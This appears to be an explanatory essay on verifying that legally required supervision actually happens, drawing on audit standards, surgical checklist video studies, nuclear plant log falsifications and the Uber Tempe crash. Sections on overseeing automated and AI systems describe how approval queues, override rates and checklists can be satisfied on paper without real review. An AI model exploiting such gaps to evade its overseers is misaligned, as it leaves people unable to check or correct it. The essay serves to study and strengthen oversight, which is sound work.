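# Supervision required by law but not measured: how to verify that oversight happened

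## What it means to verify that supervision happened

Many laws require a person to supervise an activity that is dangerous or automated. These laws cover food factories, chemical plants, banks, hospitals and, more recently, organisations whose software makes or recommends decisions about people. Many impose a process duty, which requires the organisation to have an arrangement in place, typically a named individual, a written procedure and a set of records. A duty of result would instead require an outcome, such as an error rate below a fixed limit. Verifying supervision means finding out whether anyone under the required arrangement watched the activity, checked it and could have stepped in.

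Suppose a lender uses software to recommend whether to grant each loan, and an employee must approve every recommendation before it takes effect. The lender keeps a letter appointing the employee as reviewer, a procedure for the review, and a log with the employee's electronic signature beside each of the last 500 recommendations. An inspector can learn from these records that the lender set up a review and that somebody using the employee's login approved 500 recommendations. The inspector cannot learn whether the employee compared the recommendations with the applicants' documents, because the records would be the same if the employee had approved them all without reading the applications.

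A 2026 legal commentary on Mondaq, a website that carries articles by law firms, traces this confusion to the word "control", which organisations use for a rule stated in a policy, the mechanism that puts the rule into practice, and the evidence that the mechanism worked. The lender has the rule and part of the mechanism, since the software waits for an approval. Its evidence is only the approvals themselves, which do not record what the reviewer saw or considered.

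### Four claims about a supervisor

Someone who describes a system as supervised may be making any of four claims:

1. The organisation appointed a supervisor.
2. The supervisor looked at the work.
3. The supervisor could have caught a fault and acted on it.
4. The supervision reduced harm.

Documents show whether someone was appointed to supervise, because the appointment itself is made on paper. The letter in the lender's file gives the name of the designated person, the individual whom a law or a firm names as responsible for supervision. An inspector needs little more than that letter, and perhaps a conversation, to confirm that this person exists and knows about the job.

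It is harder to verify that the supervisor looked, since the signature in the log is the supervisor's own statement. Documented compliance is the share of required acts that the responsible people's own records report as done. Measured compliance is the share backed by proof that did not come from the supervised people. The proof usually comes from an independent record, such as door-access data, video or system timestamps. If the lender's document store had logged every opening of an applicant's payslips, and the log had only 20 openings for 500 approvals, the inspector would know that most approvals were signed without the payslips being opened. Even then, the log would show only that a document was on a screen, not that the supervisor paid attention to it. Time spent on a page is a proxy measure, which is easy to record and stands in for judgement that cannot be recorded directly. The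 inspector would also want to know the coverage of the review, which is the share of the software's activity that a person or a monitoring tool examined at all. A reviewer who carefully studies every loan above a certain size may still see only a small part of what the system does.

Software companies keep unusually good traces of this kind. When a programmer proposes a change to shared code (a "pull request"), the system records a colleague's approval and any written comments. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of one company over time, found that the share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%, while approvals without any comment stayed at roughly 50%. A comment shows that somebody read at least part of the change, but a reviewer who approves without commenting may have read it closely or not at all. The figures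 therefore show that visible human review declined, but they don't measure how much reviewers read before approving without comment.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out the preconditions for claiming that a supervisor could have caught a fault. The relevant information has to reach the supervisor, who must notice it and interpret it correctly. The supervisor also needs the capacity to act, including permission, skill and willingness, and an intervention that is feasible in the circumstances. If any of these is missing, the claim fails. For example, the reviewer in the Mondaq commentary has permission to reject any output but lacks the time, because the employer expects several hundred decisions by the end of the day.

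Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking, can also defeat it. The EU AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, describes this bias as "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. A reviewer with this bias may open every file and spend a reasonable time on each, so that every independent record shows they looked, and still agree with nearly everything because the system has already given an answer.

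Evidence for this claim has to come from testing the arrangement. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends observing whether the reviewer receives the evidence the procedure calls for, whether a rejection blocks every path to the action, and whether a modified action needs a fresh approval. The author audited an approval queue they had designed to keep certain decisions in human hands, and it failed. The same work summarises Ben Green's 2022 comparison of 41 government oversight policies with research on how people work with computers. Green concluded that people generally could not perform the functions the policies gave them. If he is right, many supervisors were indisputably appointed but cannot do what their role requires.

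The claim that matters most to the public is that supervision reduces harm. Gaube and colleagues define the effectiveness of oversight by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. Showing that supervision reduces harm requires a comparison with the same system running unsupervised or under a different form of supervision, which few organisations can provide. A low rate of harm is not enough evidence, because a good machine with an idle supervisor also has a low rate of harm. Supervision can also make outcomes worse, because supervisors introduce errors and biases of their own, for instance by overruling a machine that was right.

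### Design and operating effectiveness

Financial auditors faced a version of this problem long before anyone had to supervise software. A company's accounts depend on internal controls, many of which consist of one person reviewing another's work. In the United States, auditors of larger listed companies must give an opinion on whether those controls are effective. *AS 2201*, the standard for that work from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees these auditors, has them test two separate properties. A control has design effectiveness if it would prevent or detect material errors and fraud when carried out as prescribed by people with the necessary authority and competence. It has operating effectiveness if it actually works as designed and the person performing it has that authority and competence.

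The lender's procedure might easily pass the design test. An auditor could read it, talk to the staff, follow one application from arrival to decision, and conclude that a competent reviewer who followed the procedure would find most bad recommendations. This would not show what happened in the other 499 cases. Operating effectiveness covers whether the supervisor looked and, in large part, whether the supervisor could catch a fault. It does not cover whether the review prevented harm, because a review can work exactly as designed and still help nobody if the faults it finds are not the ones that hurt people.

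The PCAOB ranks four ways of testing whether a control works, from the least evidence ordinarily produced to the most: asking people about the control, watching it operate, inspecting documents, and re-performing it. Asking is never sufficient alone. Although inspecting documents ranks second-highest, the lender's file provides little evidence because documents have to show the control operating, and a signature barely does that. The PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) states that checking that someone signed off a manager's review "provides little or no evidence by itself about the control's effectiveness."

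The alert gives the example of a company with four branches. Each month, the financial controller of each branch compares expenses with the previous year and with the forecast, investigates any difference above a set threshold, and discusses the results with the chief financial officer. To test whether this review works, an auditor checks whether the threshold is low enough to expose a serious error and whether the controllers are competent, rather than counting signatures. Then, for selected months, the auditor obtains the information the controller used, traces the steps of the investigation, and repeats the analysis to see whether the same differences stand out.

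This is laborious, and some professionals skip it. According to the same alert, inspectors examined 309 audits and found that in 46 of them (15%) the audit firm had given its opinion on internal control without enough evidence. Inspectors often cited insufficient testing of management reviews. These firms had a detailed standard to follow and faced inspection, so organisations that certify their own supervisors without either will probably do no better.

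The PCAOB also bars auditors who find no errors in the accounts from concluding that the controls over them work, because the accounts might be right for other reasons. By the same reasoning, a year without complaints is no evidence that the lender's employee reviewed anything.

### Why laws prescribe the process

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) still gives a good answer to why legislators impose process duties, which leave so much unproved, instead of simply demanding results. It distinguishes rules by the stage at which the state intervenes. The state can prescribe the technology a firm must use, set the outcome the firm must reach, or require the firm to plan and manage its own risks. Most process duties to supervise are of the third kind, which Coglianese and Lazer call management-based regulation.

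They argue that the right kind of rule depends on what the regulator can easily find out. If it can measure outcomes, it should set a performance standard and let firms find the least costly way to meet it. If outcomes are hard to measure but firms are similar and their technology is stable, the regulator can work out one good method and require every firm to use it. Management-based rules make sense when outcomes are hard to measure and firms differ or their technology changes. Firms then know far more about their own hazards than the regulator does, and the rules are meant to use that knowledge by requiring firms to analyse the hazards and write down what they will do.

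Food safety is one of the cases in *Management-Based Regulation*. American meat inspectors had long examined carcasses by sight and smell, a poor way to find microbes. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry firms to identify the points in their process where contamination can be controlled, set a limit at each, monitor it and keep records. Regulators took the same approach to chemical safety after the 1984 accident in Bhopal, India, which killed more than 2,000 people.

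Duties of result have another problem: disasters of that sort are too rare to be a good measure of safety. Suppose one plant has a 1% chance of a serious accident each year and another has a 2% chance. The safer plant has about a 90% chance of going ten years without an accident, and the more dangerous one has about an 82% chance. A regulator who waited for results would learn very little in those ten years, and would have to wait for a serious accident to learn it.

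The case for process duties is serious, but whether such a duty changes more than a firm's paperwork depends on the firm's incentives, which Coglianese and Lazer model in two stages. A firm first decides whether to plan, at a cost C, and then whether to carry out the plan, which brings it a net gain or loss M. If M is positive, the firm will carry out the plan unprompted. If M is negative, it will do so only when the expected penalty for not carrying it out exceeds the loss. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals shows the favourable case, because it relied on firms discovering that using fewer chemicals saved them money. The law obliges firms to plan reductions but not to follow their plans, and in one survey about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. Because the facilities reported this themselves, the figure measures documented compliance,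 and "some" is an undemanding standard.

Real supervision seldom pays for itself in that way. The lender bears the cost of a reviewer's hours, while much of the benefit goes to applicants whom the software would have wrongly refused. M is then plausibly negative, so whether the lender supervises depends on the expected penalty, which is the size of the sanction multiplied by the chance of discovery. An inspector who sees only the file has almost no chance of discovering that the employee did not look, so the expected penalty is close to zero however large the sanction. On this model, lenders will therefore adopt the required procedure but not carry it out, even if the law demands both. Coglianese and Lazer think the most common situation is probably the one in which the state must enforce both stages.

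Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, gave a reason to expect this in *The Audit Society* (1997). He argued that political demands for accountability had spread auditing from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment, and that these demands did not fit well with what audits can do. Organisations responded by putting their performance into a form that auditors could handle. According to LSE's summary of his research, they adopted quantitative measures to become "auditable" and "inspectable". On this account, inspectors ask for the record because they cannot observe the judgement, organisations learn to produce good records, and after some years everybody takes supervision to mean the record.

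Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, imagine a checklist for oversight of automated systems, covering items such as whether the overseer has been trained, whether someone has told them about automation bias, and whether there is a stop button. An auditor could complete it in a morning. They also describe testing overseers on the system and counting how many faulty outputs they find. This requires experimental expertise, may not transfer between workplaces, and may need repeating whenever the system or the staff change. The checklist is so much less work that it has a large advantage whatever its merits. Relying on it can lead to what *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, calls ceremonial review, in which a person formally signs off an output without questioning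 the evidence or reasoning behind it.

Power's argument describes a tendency and does not prove that records are worthless. Power (2021) later argued in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* that the audit trail shapes people's dispositions so that they go on producing auditable accounts, but also that auditing does not inherently subvert the values it is supposed to protect and may enhance them. A requirement to write a reason for each approval might well make some reviewers think of one. Finding out whether it does so in a given workplace requires evidence beyond the records.

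### Why careful supervision leaves so little trace

Another obstacle is that supervision becomes visible mainly when the supervisor intervenes, and the supervisor of a good system rarely has reason to. This would be true even if everyone involved were honest and diligent. The measure organisations most often have is the override rate, the share of an automated system's outputs that the human reviewer changes or rejects. It can be weak evidence of checking, even though it looks direct, as a small calculation shows.

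Suppose that 0.5% of the lender's recommendations are faulty, and that a careful reviewer catches 80% of the faulty ones. Leaving aside false alarms, in which the reviewer rejects a sound recommendation, the override rate is

0.005 × 0.8 = 0.004, or 0.4%.

In 500 cases this reviewer will on average reject two recommendations. The actual number varies by luck, however, and if the cases are independent the chance of no rejections at all is

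(1 − 0.004)^500 ≈ 0.13.

About one time in eight, a careful reviewer approves all 500 cases and produces the same log as a reviewer who approves everything without looking. Over 50 cases the chance is 82%, so a short log is almost useless for telling the two apart. The chance falls below 5% at about 750 cases.

In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI systems that write, defend and test software, Ghanem (2026) proposes that an operator who never overrides a machine with a non-zero error rate is not reviewing. This rule is too harsh for individuals, because among 100 careful reviewers with 500 cases each, about 13 would have no overrides by chance. It is a good rule for the lender as a whole, since the 100 reviewers together would be expected to make some 200 overrides, and finding none at all could not be luck.

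A positive override rate is also hard to interpret, because it is the product of two unknown quantities, the rate of faults and the share that the reviewer catches. A rate of 0.4% could mean that the software errs in 0.5% of cases and the reviewer catches 80% of the errors, or that it errs in 4% of cases and the reviewer catches 10%. The log would look the same. If the reviewer who catches 80% of errors also rejects 1% of sound recommendations, the override rate rises to about 1.4%, and about 70% of the overrides are mistaken. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns against taking a high correction rate as a sign of good oversight, and asks for a qualitative review of cases alongside the numbers.

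To separate the two quantities, someone other than the reviewer has to know which outputs were faulty. A second person can re-examine a sample without seeing the first verdict, which auditors call re-performance, but at a fault rate of 0.5% a sample of 200 will contain only one fault on average. A planted test takes less work. The tester puts a known fault into the normal workflow and sees whether the supervisor finds it, as airports do with images of weapons in X-ray scans of luggage. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends this for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps) whose actions need human approval, with the planted action blocked before it can have any effect. It lists the test beside approval times, rejection rates and sampled review quality, and adds that if the approvals are a formality, the firm should describe the agent as more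 autonomous than its policy currently does.

Planted faults may also be easier to see than the ones the machine really makes, particularly for a reviewer who reads the machine's answer before forming a view and so tends to share its blind spots. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper on AI systems that write, defend and test software, proposes to measure this gap by dividing the share of the machine's own faults that a checker misses by the share missed among independently planted faults. If the lender's reviewer misses 20% of planted faults but half of the software's own, the ratio is 2.5, and the reviewer catches only 50% of the software's own faults despite catching 80% in the test.

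## Signed records compared with what was done in operating theatres and nuclear plants

Most workplaces have only signed records, so they can't compare documented with measured compliance. Some hospitals also have video of their operating theatres, and nuclear power plants have electronic locks that log each card a worker presents. Researchers and inspectors have compared both with signed records. At one hospital, the records contained nearly twice as many completed checks as the video, and at each of about 30 nuclear sites, staff had logged at least one inspection that the lock data contradicted.

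### The surgical safety checklist

The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. The original has 19 items, which the surgical team goes through aloud at three points in an operation. At "sign-in", before the anaesthetic, the team confirms the patient's identity, the site of the operation, any allergies and the likely blood loss, as *Implementation of the Surgical Safety Checklist in Switzerland* describes. At "time-out", just before the first cut, the members introduce themselves and review the critical steps. At "sign-out", before the patient leaves the theatre, they check items such as the instrument count and the labelling of specimens.

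Most operating theatres have to use a surgical safety checklist. Somebody ticks off the items, and the purpose is for colleagues to check one another before a step they cannot undo. This is a process duty relevant here, though it is not supervision in the ordinary sense, because no outsider watches the surgeon. *Utilization of surgical safety checklists by urological surgeons in Germany* reports that deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% in the eight hospitals around the world that first introduced the checklist.

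Researchers soon found that surgical teams were skipping much of the checklist. Levy, Senter and Hawkins (2012), in *Implementing a surgical checklist*, reported poor adherence to individual items at a children's hospital and blamed the way the hospital had introduced the checklist. Hospitals in Colorado reported that using the checklist was standard practice, but a statewide survey suggested otherwise. Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015), in *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, then collected 854 direct observations from ten hospitals and found compliance inadequate. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ, 2024) suggests that teams performed at least 80% of the items in about half of all cases. Several staff interviewed for *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* said that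 people marked the checklist as complete when it was not.

### Video against the medical record

*Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) offers the clearest comparison. It checked the electronic medical records of 45 operations against video of the same operations, all performed in one gynaecological theatre in Copenhagen between August and October 2021. A system called the OR Black Box recorded picture and sound, along with the patient's vital signs and data from the equipment. The hospital's version of the checklist has 28 items, which appear only on a computer screen, where a nurse ticks them off. Three researchers watched the recordings and counted an item as done if at least one member of staff addressed it aloud at the right stage of the operation.

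| Phase | Items | Mean share done, medical record | Mean share done, video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | 15 | 80% | 40% |
| Time-out | 8 | 95% | 47% |
| Sign-out | 5 | 92% | 57% |
| Overall | 28 | 89% | 47% |

In the best operation on video, the team completed only 72% of the items, whereas half of the medical records had about 98% or more of them ticked. The video figure for sign-out is probably too high. Its lowest value is 20%, so it seems to leave out the nine operations in which the team held no sign-out. Counting those nine as zero would lower it to about 46%.

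A less detailed measure would have missed nearly all of this. If the hospital had checked only whether each phase took place, the records and videos would have agreed completely on sign-in and time-out, which every team held. They would have differed on sign-out, which appears in 93% of the records but 80% of the videos. At least six patients therefore have a recorded sign-out that happened at the wrong time or not at all.

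The researchers' strict definition of a completed item accounts for some of the gap. A nurse who silently reads the patient's wristband has checked the patient's identity, but on video the item counts as not done. The 47% is therefore better read as the share of items the team spoke about than as the share anyone checked. Speaking is still part of the duty, because the checklist is meant to give everyone in the room the same information. The researchers also accepted some inexact wording, such as a question about loose teeth, which they counted as a check on airway problems.

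The pattern of ticks at sign-in is another reason to distrust the records. In 31 of the 45 records, the nurse had ticked the risk of aspiration, the need for antibiotics, the risk of blood loss, the display of scans and the check of the anaesthesia machine. In the other 14, nobody had ticked any of these five items. Five such different checks are unlikely to have always happened together or not at all. Two habits of filling in the form would explain the pattern much better, and in that case the ticks reflect who filled it in.

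The video also captured things the medical record has no field for. Møller and colleagues counted someone as focused if they had stopped other tasks, such as opening instruments or using a phone, and on average 76% of those present had done so. The typical time-out covered eight items in about 42 seconds. When people joined an operation partway through, the team did not repeat any of the checks for them. These findings come from one theatre and one specialty, so records elsewhere may not be wrong by the same amount.

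### What Ontario's mandate could and could not show

From July 2010, Ontario's hospitals had to publish how often they used the surgical safety checklist. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) treated the province's policy as a natural experiment. They asked every acute-care hospital when it had adopted the checklist, then used administrative health data to compare patients who had surgery in the three months before adoption with those who had surgery in the three months after. The comparison covered 101 hospitals. A later review, *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, gives the patient numbers as 109,341 before adoption and 106,360 after.

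Almost all of the hospitals reported compliance above 90%, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World*. Deaths within 30 days fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither these changes nor those in readmissions and emergency visits were statistically significant. The whole province appeared to have adopted the checklist without any benefit to patients.

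Defenders of the checklist replied that the province had adopted it mainly on paper. Among them was Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health, whose editorial accompanied the study and was covered in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. *When checklists work and when they don’t*, a post on the health-policy blog The Incidental Economist, made the case at more length. It argued that many teams were probably not using the checklist, because Ontario's programme had involved no team training, no adaptation to local needs and no tracking of adoption. It also argued that the study was too small. The unadjusted fall in deaths had a p-value of 0.07, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and about 20% of the cases were eye operations, which hardly anyone dies from.

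A rough calculation from the two published death rates and the number of patients, ignoring differences in patients' risk, gives a 95% confidence interval from a fall in deaths of about 18% to a rise of about 1%. This rules out Ontario's mandate having produced anything like the near-halving in the first eight hospitals, though it doesn't show what a well-executed checklist can do. The interval is also consistent with a smaller benefit. If the fall from 0.71% to 0.65% was real, it amounted to about 64 fewer deaths in three months.

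Deaths alone cannot reveal whether the checklist was weak or the teams did not carry it out. Suppose that full execution cuts deaths by 47%, as the original results would imply, and that the mandate led teams to execute it fully in an extra 20% of operations. Total deaths would then fall by

0.47 × 0.20 ≈ 0.09, or 9%,

which is about what Ontario recorded. A much weaker checklist that cuts deaths by 9%, newly carried out in every operation, would produce the same figure. The override rate has the same defect, since it too is the product of two unknown quantities. The hospitals' own reports were supposed to supply one of the two here, but a reported rate above 90% is compatible with either story.

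To separate them, researchers must measure execution in the same operations whose outcomes they count. Salgado, Barber and Danic argue that nobody can judge the checklist's effectiveness without measuring execution, which they did with audio recordings and a scoring system. Comparing outcomes after good and bad execution would still be misleading, because a team that runs the checklist properly probably does other things well, and a team in an emergency may skip items for a patient who was already more likely to die. AHRQ reports an association between always stopping at the three points and averted complications, but the same factors could explain it.

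A randomised comparison would be more convincing. Hospitals chosen at random would receive training and support, and researchers would use recordings to confirm that execution had risen there before comparing deaths with those at other hospitals. If execution rose a great deal and deaths did not fall, the checklist itself would be at fault. Some evidence suggests hospitals can raise execution that far. ECRI (2014), a patient-safety organisation, describes a children's hospital that raised execution from 30% to 96% of cases in two years after it adapted the checklist to its own needs and made clear what it expected of staff. At first, the hospital had expected surgeons to lead the checklist without specifying their role.

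Such a trial would have to be very large. Detecting a fall in the death rate from 0.71% to 0.65% with 80% probability takes roughly 300,000 operations in each group, nearly three times what Ontario had, and more if whole hospitals are randomised rather than single operations. Smaller studies will therefore keep reaching different results. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 of them, found improvement in some but not in others. A hospital can find out from a few dozen recordings whether its teams carry out the checks, without waiting for an answer about deaths.

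### How observation changes behaviour

Recordings and observers introduce their own bias, known as the Hawthorne effect, because people behave differently when they know someone is watching. This effect is convenient to measure in hand hygiene because hospitals already send auditors to count how often staff clean their hands, and can install sensors that keep counting after the auditors leave.

*Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* describes a study in two rooms of an intensive care unit in São Paulo. In the second phase, human observers recorded staff cleaning their hands on 64.7% of the occasions that called for it, and sensors running at the same time recorded 70.6%. When no observer was present, the sensors recorded 40.3%, across 26,421 occasions. Faulty sensors are unlikely to explain the drop, because the sensors had recorded a higher rate than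 the observers when both were in use. The absence of observers may not explain all of it either, since the sensors in the unobserved period were an enhanced version and ran around the clock, and night work may be different. Even so, an auditor who relied on the human observers would have concluded that staff complied about two-thirds of the time, when the usual figure was probably closer to two-fifths.

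Hospitals have tried to hide their auditors, with limited success. In *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs That Used Direct Observation*, an infection-prevention specialist described a nurse who saw the auditors arrive and went to warn colleagues on a ward round to wash their hands. Another hospital used students as auditors, but staff worked out why they were there after the first month. In *Effect of Frequency of Changing Point-of-Use Reminder Signs*, observers were given a cover story and each session was limited to 15 minutes, because earlier work had found that compliance starts to rise after about that long.

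Automatic counting avoids much of this but records less. *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting* notes that experts still widely regard trained observers as the best method, because only they can monitor all five moments in patient care when staff should clean their hands. It also mentions one comparison in which the rate under direct observation was three times the automatically recorded rate. The study in *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations* used sanitiser dispensers connected by Wi-Fi and needed only ten observation periods in five weeks to find a statistically significant effect. The dispensers could not record when someone should have used them but didn't, so the study had to estimate the expected number of uses from a standard patient.

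These results make announced inspections weaker evidence of what usually happens, but an inspection can still show that staff know how to do the task and have the equipment for it. If those staff comply much less often when alone, more training is unlikely to help, and the employer would do better to look at workload and motivation. The Copenhagen teams had all consented to the recording and knew that the cameras were on, which would tend to raise their 47%, so the figure may be lower on an ordinary day.

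### Operator rounds and door records

Nuclear plants have a source that is less affected by this problem. On each shift, operators walk a fixed route through the plant, checking equipment and logging readings so that they notice a leak or a failing pump early. Much of the route passes through doors that open with a key card, and the security computer records each entry through them whether or not anyone plans an audit.

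On 1 March 1992, a shift superintendent at the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire compared an operator's log of his rounds with the security computer's record of door entries. The operator had written "SAT", for satisfactory, beside several areas of the plant, but the computer had no record of his card being used to enter some of them. *Falsification of Plant Records* (1992), a notice that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sent to all plants the following month, describes this case and what other plants then found. Random checks at Haddam Neck found no problems. At Millstone, several operators had not completed rounds that they had logged. Oyster Creek was already randomly comparing door entries with logged rounds, and it too found false entries by several operators. At least one person lost their job, and others resigned or were suspended.

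The NRC then had its inspectors investigate at each plant. In October 1993 it published the results in *Verification of Plant Records (Generic Letter 93-03)*, which reported that at about 30 sites, at least one log entry disagreed with the security computer. The results show that false entries were not confined to a few bad operators at one or two plants. They do not give a rate of compliance, as the Copenhagen study does, because one bad entry among thousands was enough to put a site on the list. The NRC also warned that the plants were hard to compare because some had more card-controlled areas than others and some had checked far more entries.

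Some of the discrepancies had causes other than dishonesty. Some operators thought their signature on a log sheet meant only that somebody had done the round, not necessarily the person signing. At a number of plants, operators who had several rounds in a shift did the first rigorously and the second much less so. At one plant, managers found that nobody could reasonably finish the rounds in the time allowed, partly because operators had to put on protective clothing to enter each contaminated area and take it off when they left. Disciplining operators there would have accomplished little, and managers might never have examined the timetable if the logs had kept showing complete rounds.

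The NRC issued violation notices to the companies involved but did not fine them, mainly because they had found the false entries themselves, or in audits that followed an earlier NRC notice, and had dealt with the people responsible. This gave plants a reason to compare their own signed records with what was done. It also showed operators that someone might check, which raised the expected penalty for skipping a round.

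The practice continued. Between August and October 2016, at least 13 operators at the Vogtle plant in Georgia logged equipment checks and area inspections that they had not made, and NRC (2018) proposed a fine of $145,000. According to NRC's *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Reactor Licensees*, they had entered data for areas without going into them. The NRC later concluded that three operators at Grand Gulf in Mississippi had also logged areas they had not toured that year. In a more recent case, from August 2024, the NRC cited the company for inaccurate records of radiation surveys at the Hatch plant in Georgia and for failing to make adequate surveys.

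At Vogtle, the NRC found no safety consequences and knew of no fault that the operators had missed. Like the lender's year without complaints, this offers little reassurance, because most equipment is in order on most days and an operator who writes "satisfactory" without looking will usually be right.

The Waterford nuclear plant in Louisiana used hourly fire watches, in which a person tours an area to look for signs of fire, to compensate for impaired fire protection. Between July 2013 and April 2014, seven contract workers initialled logs for watches that they knew nobody had carried out. A supervisor at Entergy, the plant's operator, received information about suspected wrongdoing and did not act on it. The settlement in the NRC's *In the Matter of All Power Reactor Licensees* (2016) lists the changes the company had made at Waterford. Entergy now required someone to observe a fire watch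 at least twice a month and a supervisor to obtain and review key-card or door-alarm histories. It had also added an electronic system alongside the paper log.

A review of door histories can cover every tour that passes through a controlled door, while direct observation covers very few. An hourly watch produces about 720 tours a month, so two observations cover less than 0.3% of them, and the person on watch knows that someone is there. According to its list of enforcement actions, the NRC cited Waterford again in April 2019 because operators had repeatedly failed to tour all of their required areas. These operators were Entergy's own employees, and the NRC gave the company credit for identifying the problem itself.

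### Presence and inspection

Door records are much better at disproving an inspection than at proving one. If an operator logs a reading from a room at 02:00 and no card opened the door that night, the operator almost certainly did not take the reading there. An investigator would still want to rule out innocent explanations, such as a colleague holding the door or a broken card reader. If the operator's card did open the door, the investigator knows only that someone carrying it probably went in, and not whether they read the gauges.

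The timing of entries adds a little evidence. Where a plant also logs exits, or where the next door on the route is some distance away, the interval between entries puts an upper limit on the time spent in a room. Several plants found in this period that operators were finishing certain rounds much faster than managers expected. A 20-second visit to a room with 15 gauges is good evidence that nobody read them all, but a ten-minute visit is weaker evidence that someone did, because an operator can spend that time on the phone.

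Door records would probably have failed to expose one of the cases in the NRC's 1992 notice. In January 1992, two technicians at Vogtle worked on a test of instruments that help to shut down the reactor in an emergency. They did not follow the test procedure properly, and then made up the figures they entered on the calibration sheet. If they were at the equipment, checking the door records would have revealed nothing wrong. To expose the false figures, someone would have had to repeat the calibration or compare the sheet with readings stored by the instruments.

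## Drivers who supervise automated cars

Door records show only where a worker went, but the cars that Uber tested on public roads in Tempe, Arizona, also recorded where the worker looked. A camera in each car faced the operator, the employee in the driver's seat who had to watch the automated driving system and take over if it failed. On 18 March 2018, one of these cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The camera had recorded the operator looking down for much of the trip. Investigators found no sign that anyone at Uber had viewed any of the operator's earlier recordings.

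### The Tempe crash

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber's procedures required the operator to monitor the road and the driving system, and to take control in an emergency. She had to hold her hands just above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and to report unusual events on a tablet. Company policy banned using a phone at the wheel.

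The operator had a good record as a supervisor. She had completed a three-week training programme, had never received a reprimand, and had driven this route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative. On the night of the crash, she did the usual inspection of the car before setting off, which required operators to confirm that the dash cameras worked.

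Uber's software relied on the operator to brake in this kind of emergency. Its engineers worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, and had limited how hard the system could brake. If avoiding a collision required braking beyond that limit, the system waited one second before braking and did not alert the operator during the wait. If braking within the limit could not prevent the collision after that second, the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements and found that its own system would have avoided hitting her in 17 of them, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly.

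The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, and after a one-second delay, 0.2 seconds remained. The car hit her at 39 mph. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice her and begin reacting in time to prevent the crash.

The operator told investigators that she had put her personal phone in her purse and had been using the tablet just before the crash, but other records contradicted her. The tablet's log contained no interaction with her in the last 19 minutes. The inward-facing video showed her placing a phone at the bottom of the centre console before the drive. The streaming company's records showed her account playing a television show continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covered the whole trip, including 39 minutes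 on public roads.

The streaming records alone would not prove that she was watching the show, and the phone was not visible in the video, but the video did show where she looked. During the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads, she spent nearly 11 minutes (34% of the time) looking down towards the bottom of the console. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road where the car later hit Herzberg. She last looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it.

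The NTSB blamed the crash on the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system, and on Uber's ineffective oversight of its operators. It described her distraction as typical of automation complacency, a failure to monitor an automated system closely enough. Like automation bias, this problem is foreseeable, and it tends to get worse as a system becomes more reliable. Uber's test cars had already driven this route about 50,000 times.

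### Spot-checks without a count of checks

Uber said that managers randomly viewed video from the inward-facing cameras to check whether operators were following company policy. It could not document how often they did this, because it kept a record only when a manager noted an infraction. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that Uber could not supply logs showing whether or when managers had checked for phone use. Uber also said that the checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible infraction. If so, most of them were not random.

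Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks identified 18 operators who had broken the phone policy. Uber dismissed nine of them and gave the other nine remedial training, although its disciplinary rules called for dismissal if an operator used a phone while driving.

Eighteen violators may sound like many or few, but the number is not a violation rate. If each of the 18 was caught in one check, then

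violation rate = 18 ÷ number of checks.

Uber's records are consistent with managers having viewed 60 recordings and found phone use in 30% of them, or having viewed 6,000 and found it in 0.3%. The first rate would call for an immediate halt to testing, while the second might suggest that the phone policy was mostly working.

Dividing by the number of operators instead does not solve the problem. Uber employed 254 operators in Tempe at the time of the crash, and 18 is about 7% of that number, but this calculation assumes that every operator whom managers never checked was compliant. The 254 also covers only one site on one date. It excludes the nine people Uber had already dismissed, and some of the 18 may have worked elsewhere.

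Even the number of checks would not be enough to estimate how common phone use was. Managers who look mainly after a complaint will probably find more violations than they would in a random sample, and those who watch only two minutes of a long shift will miss some. To produce a usable rate, Uber would have needed to log every check, including those that found nothing, along with how the manager chose the recording and how much of it they watched.

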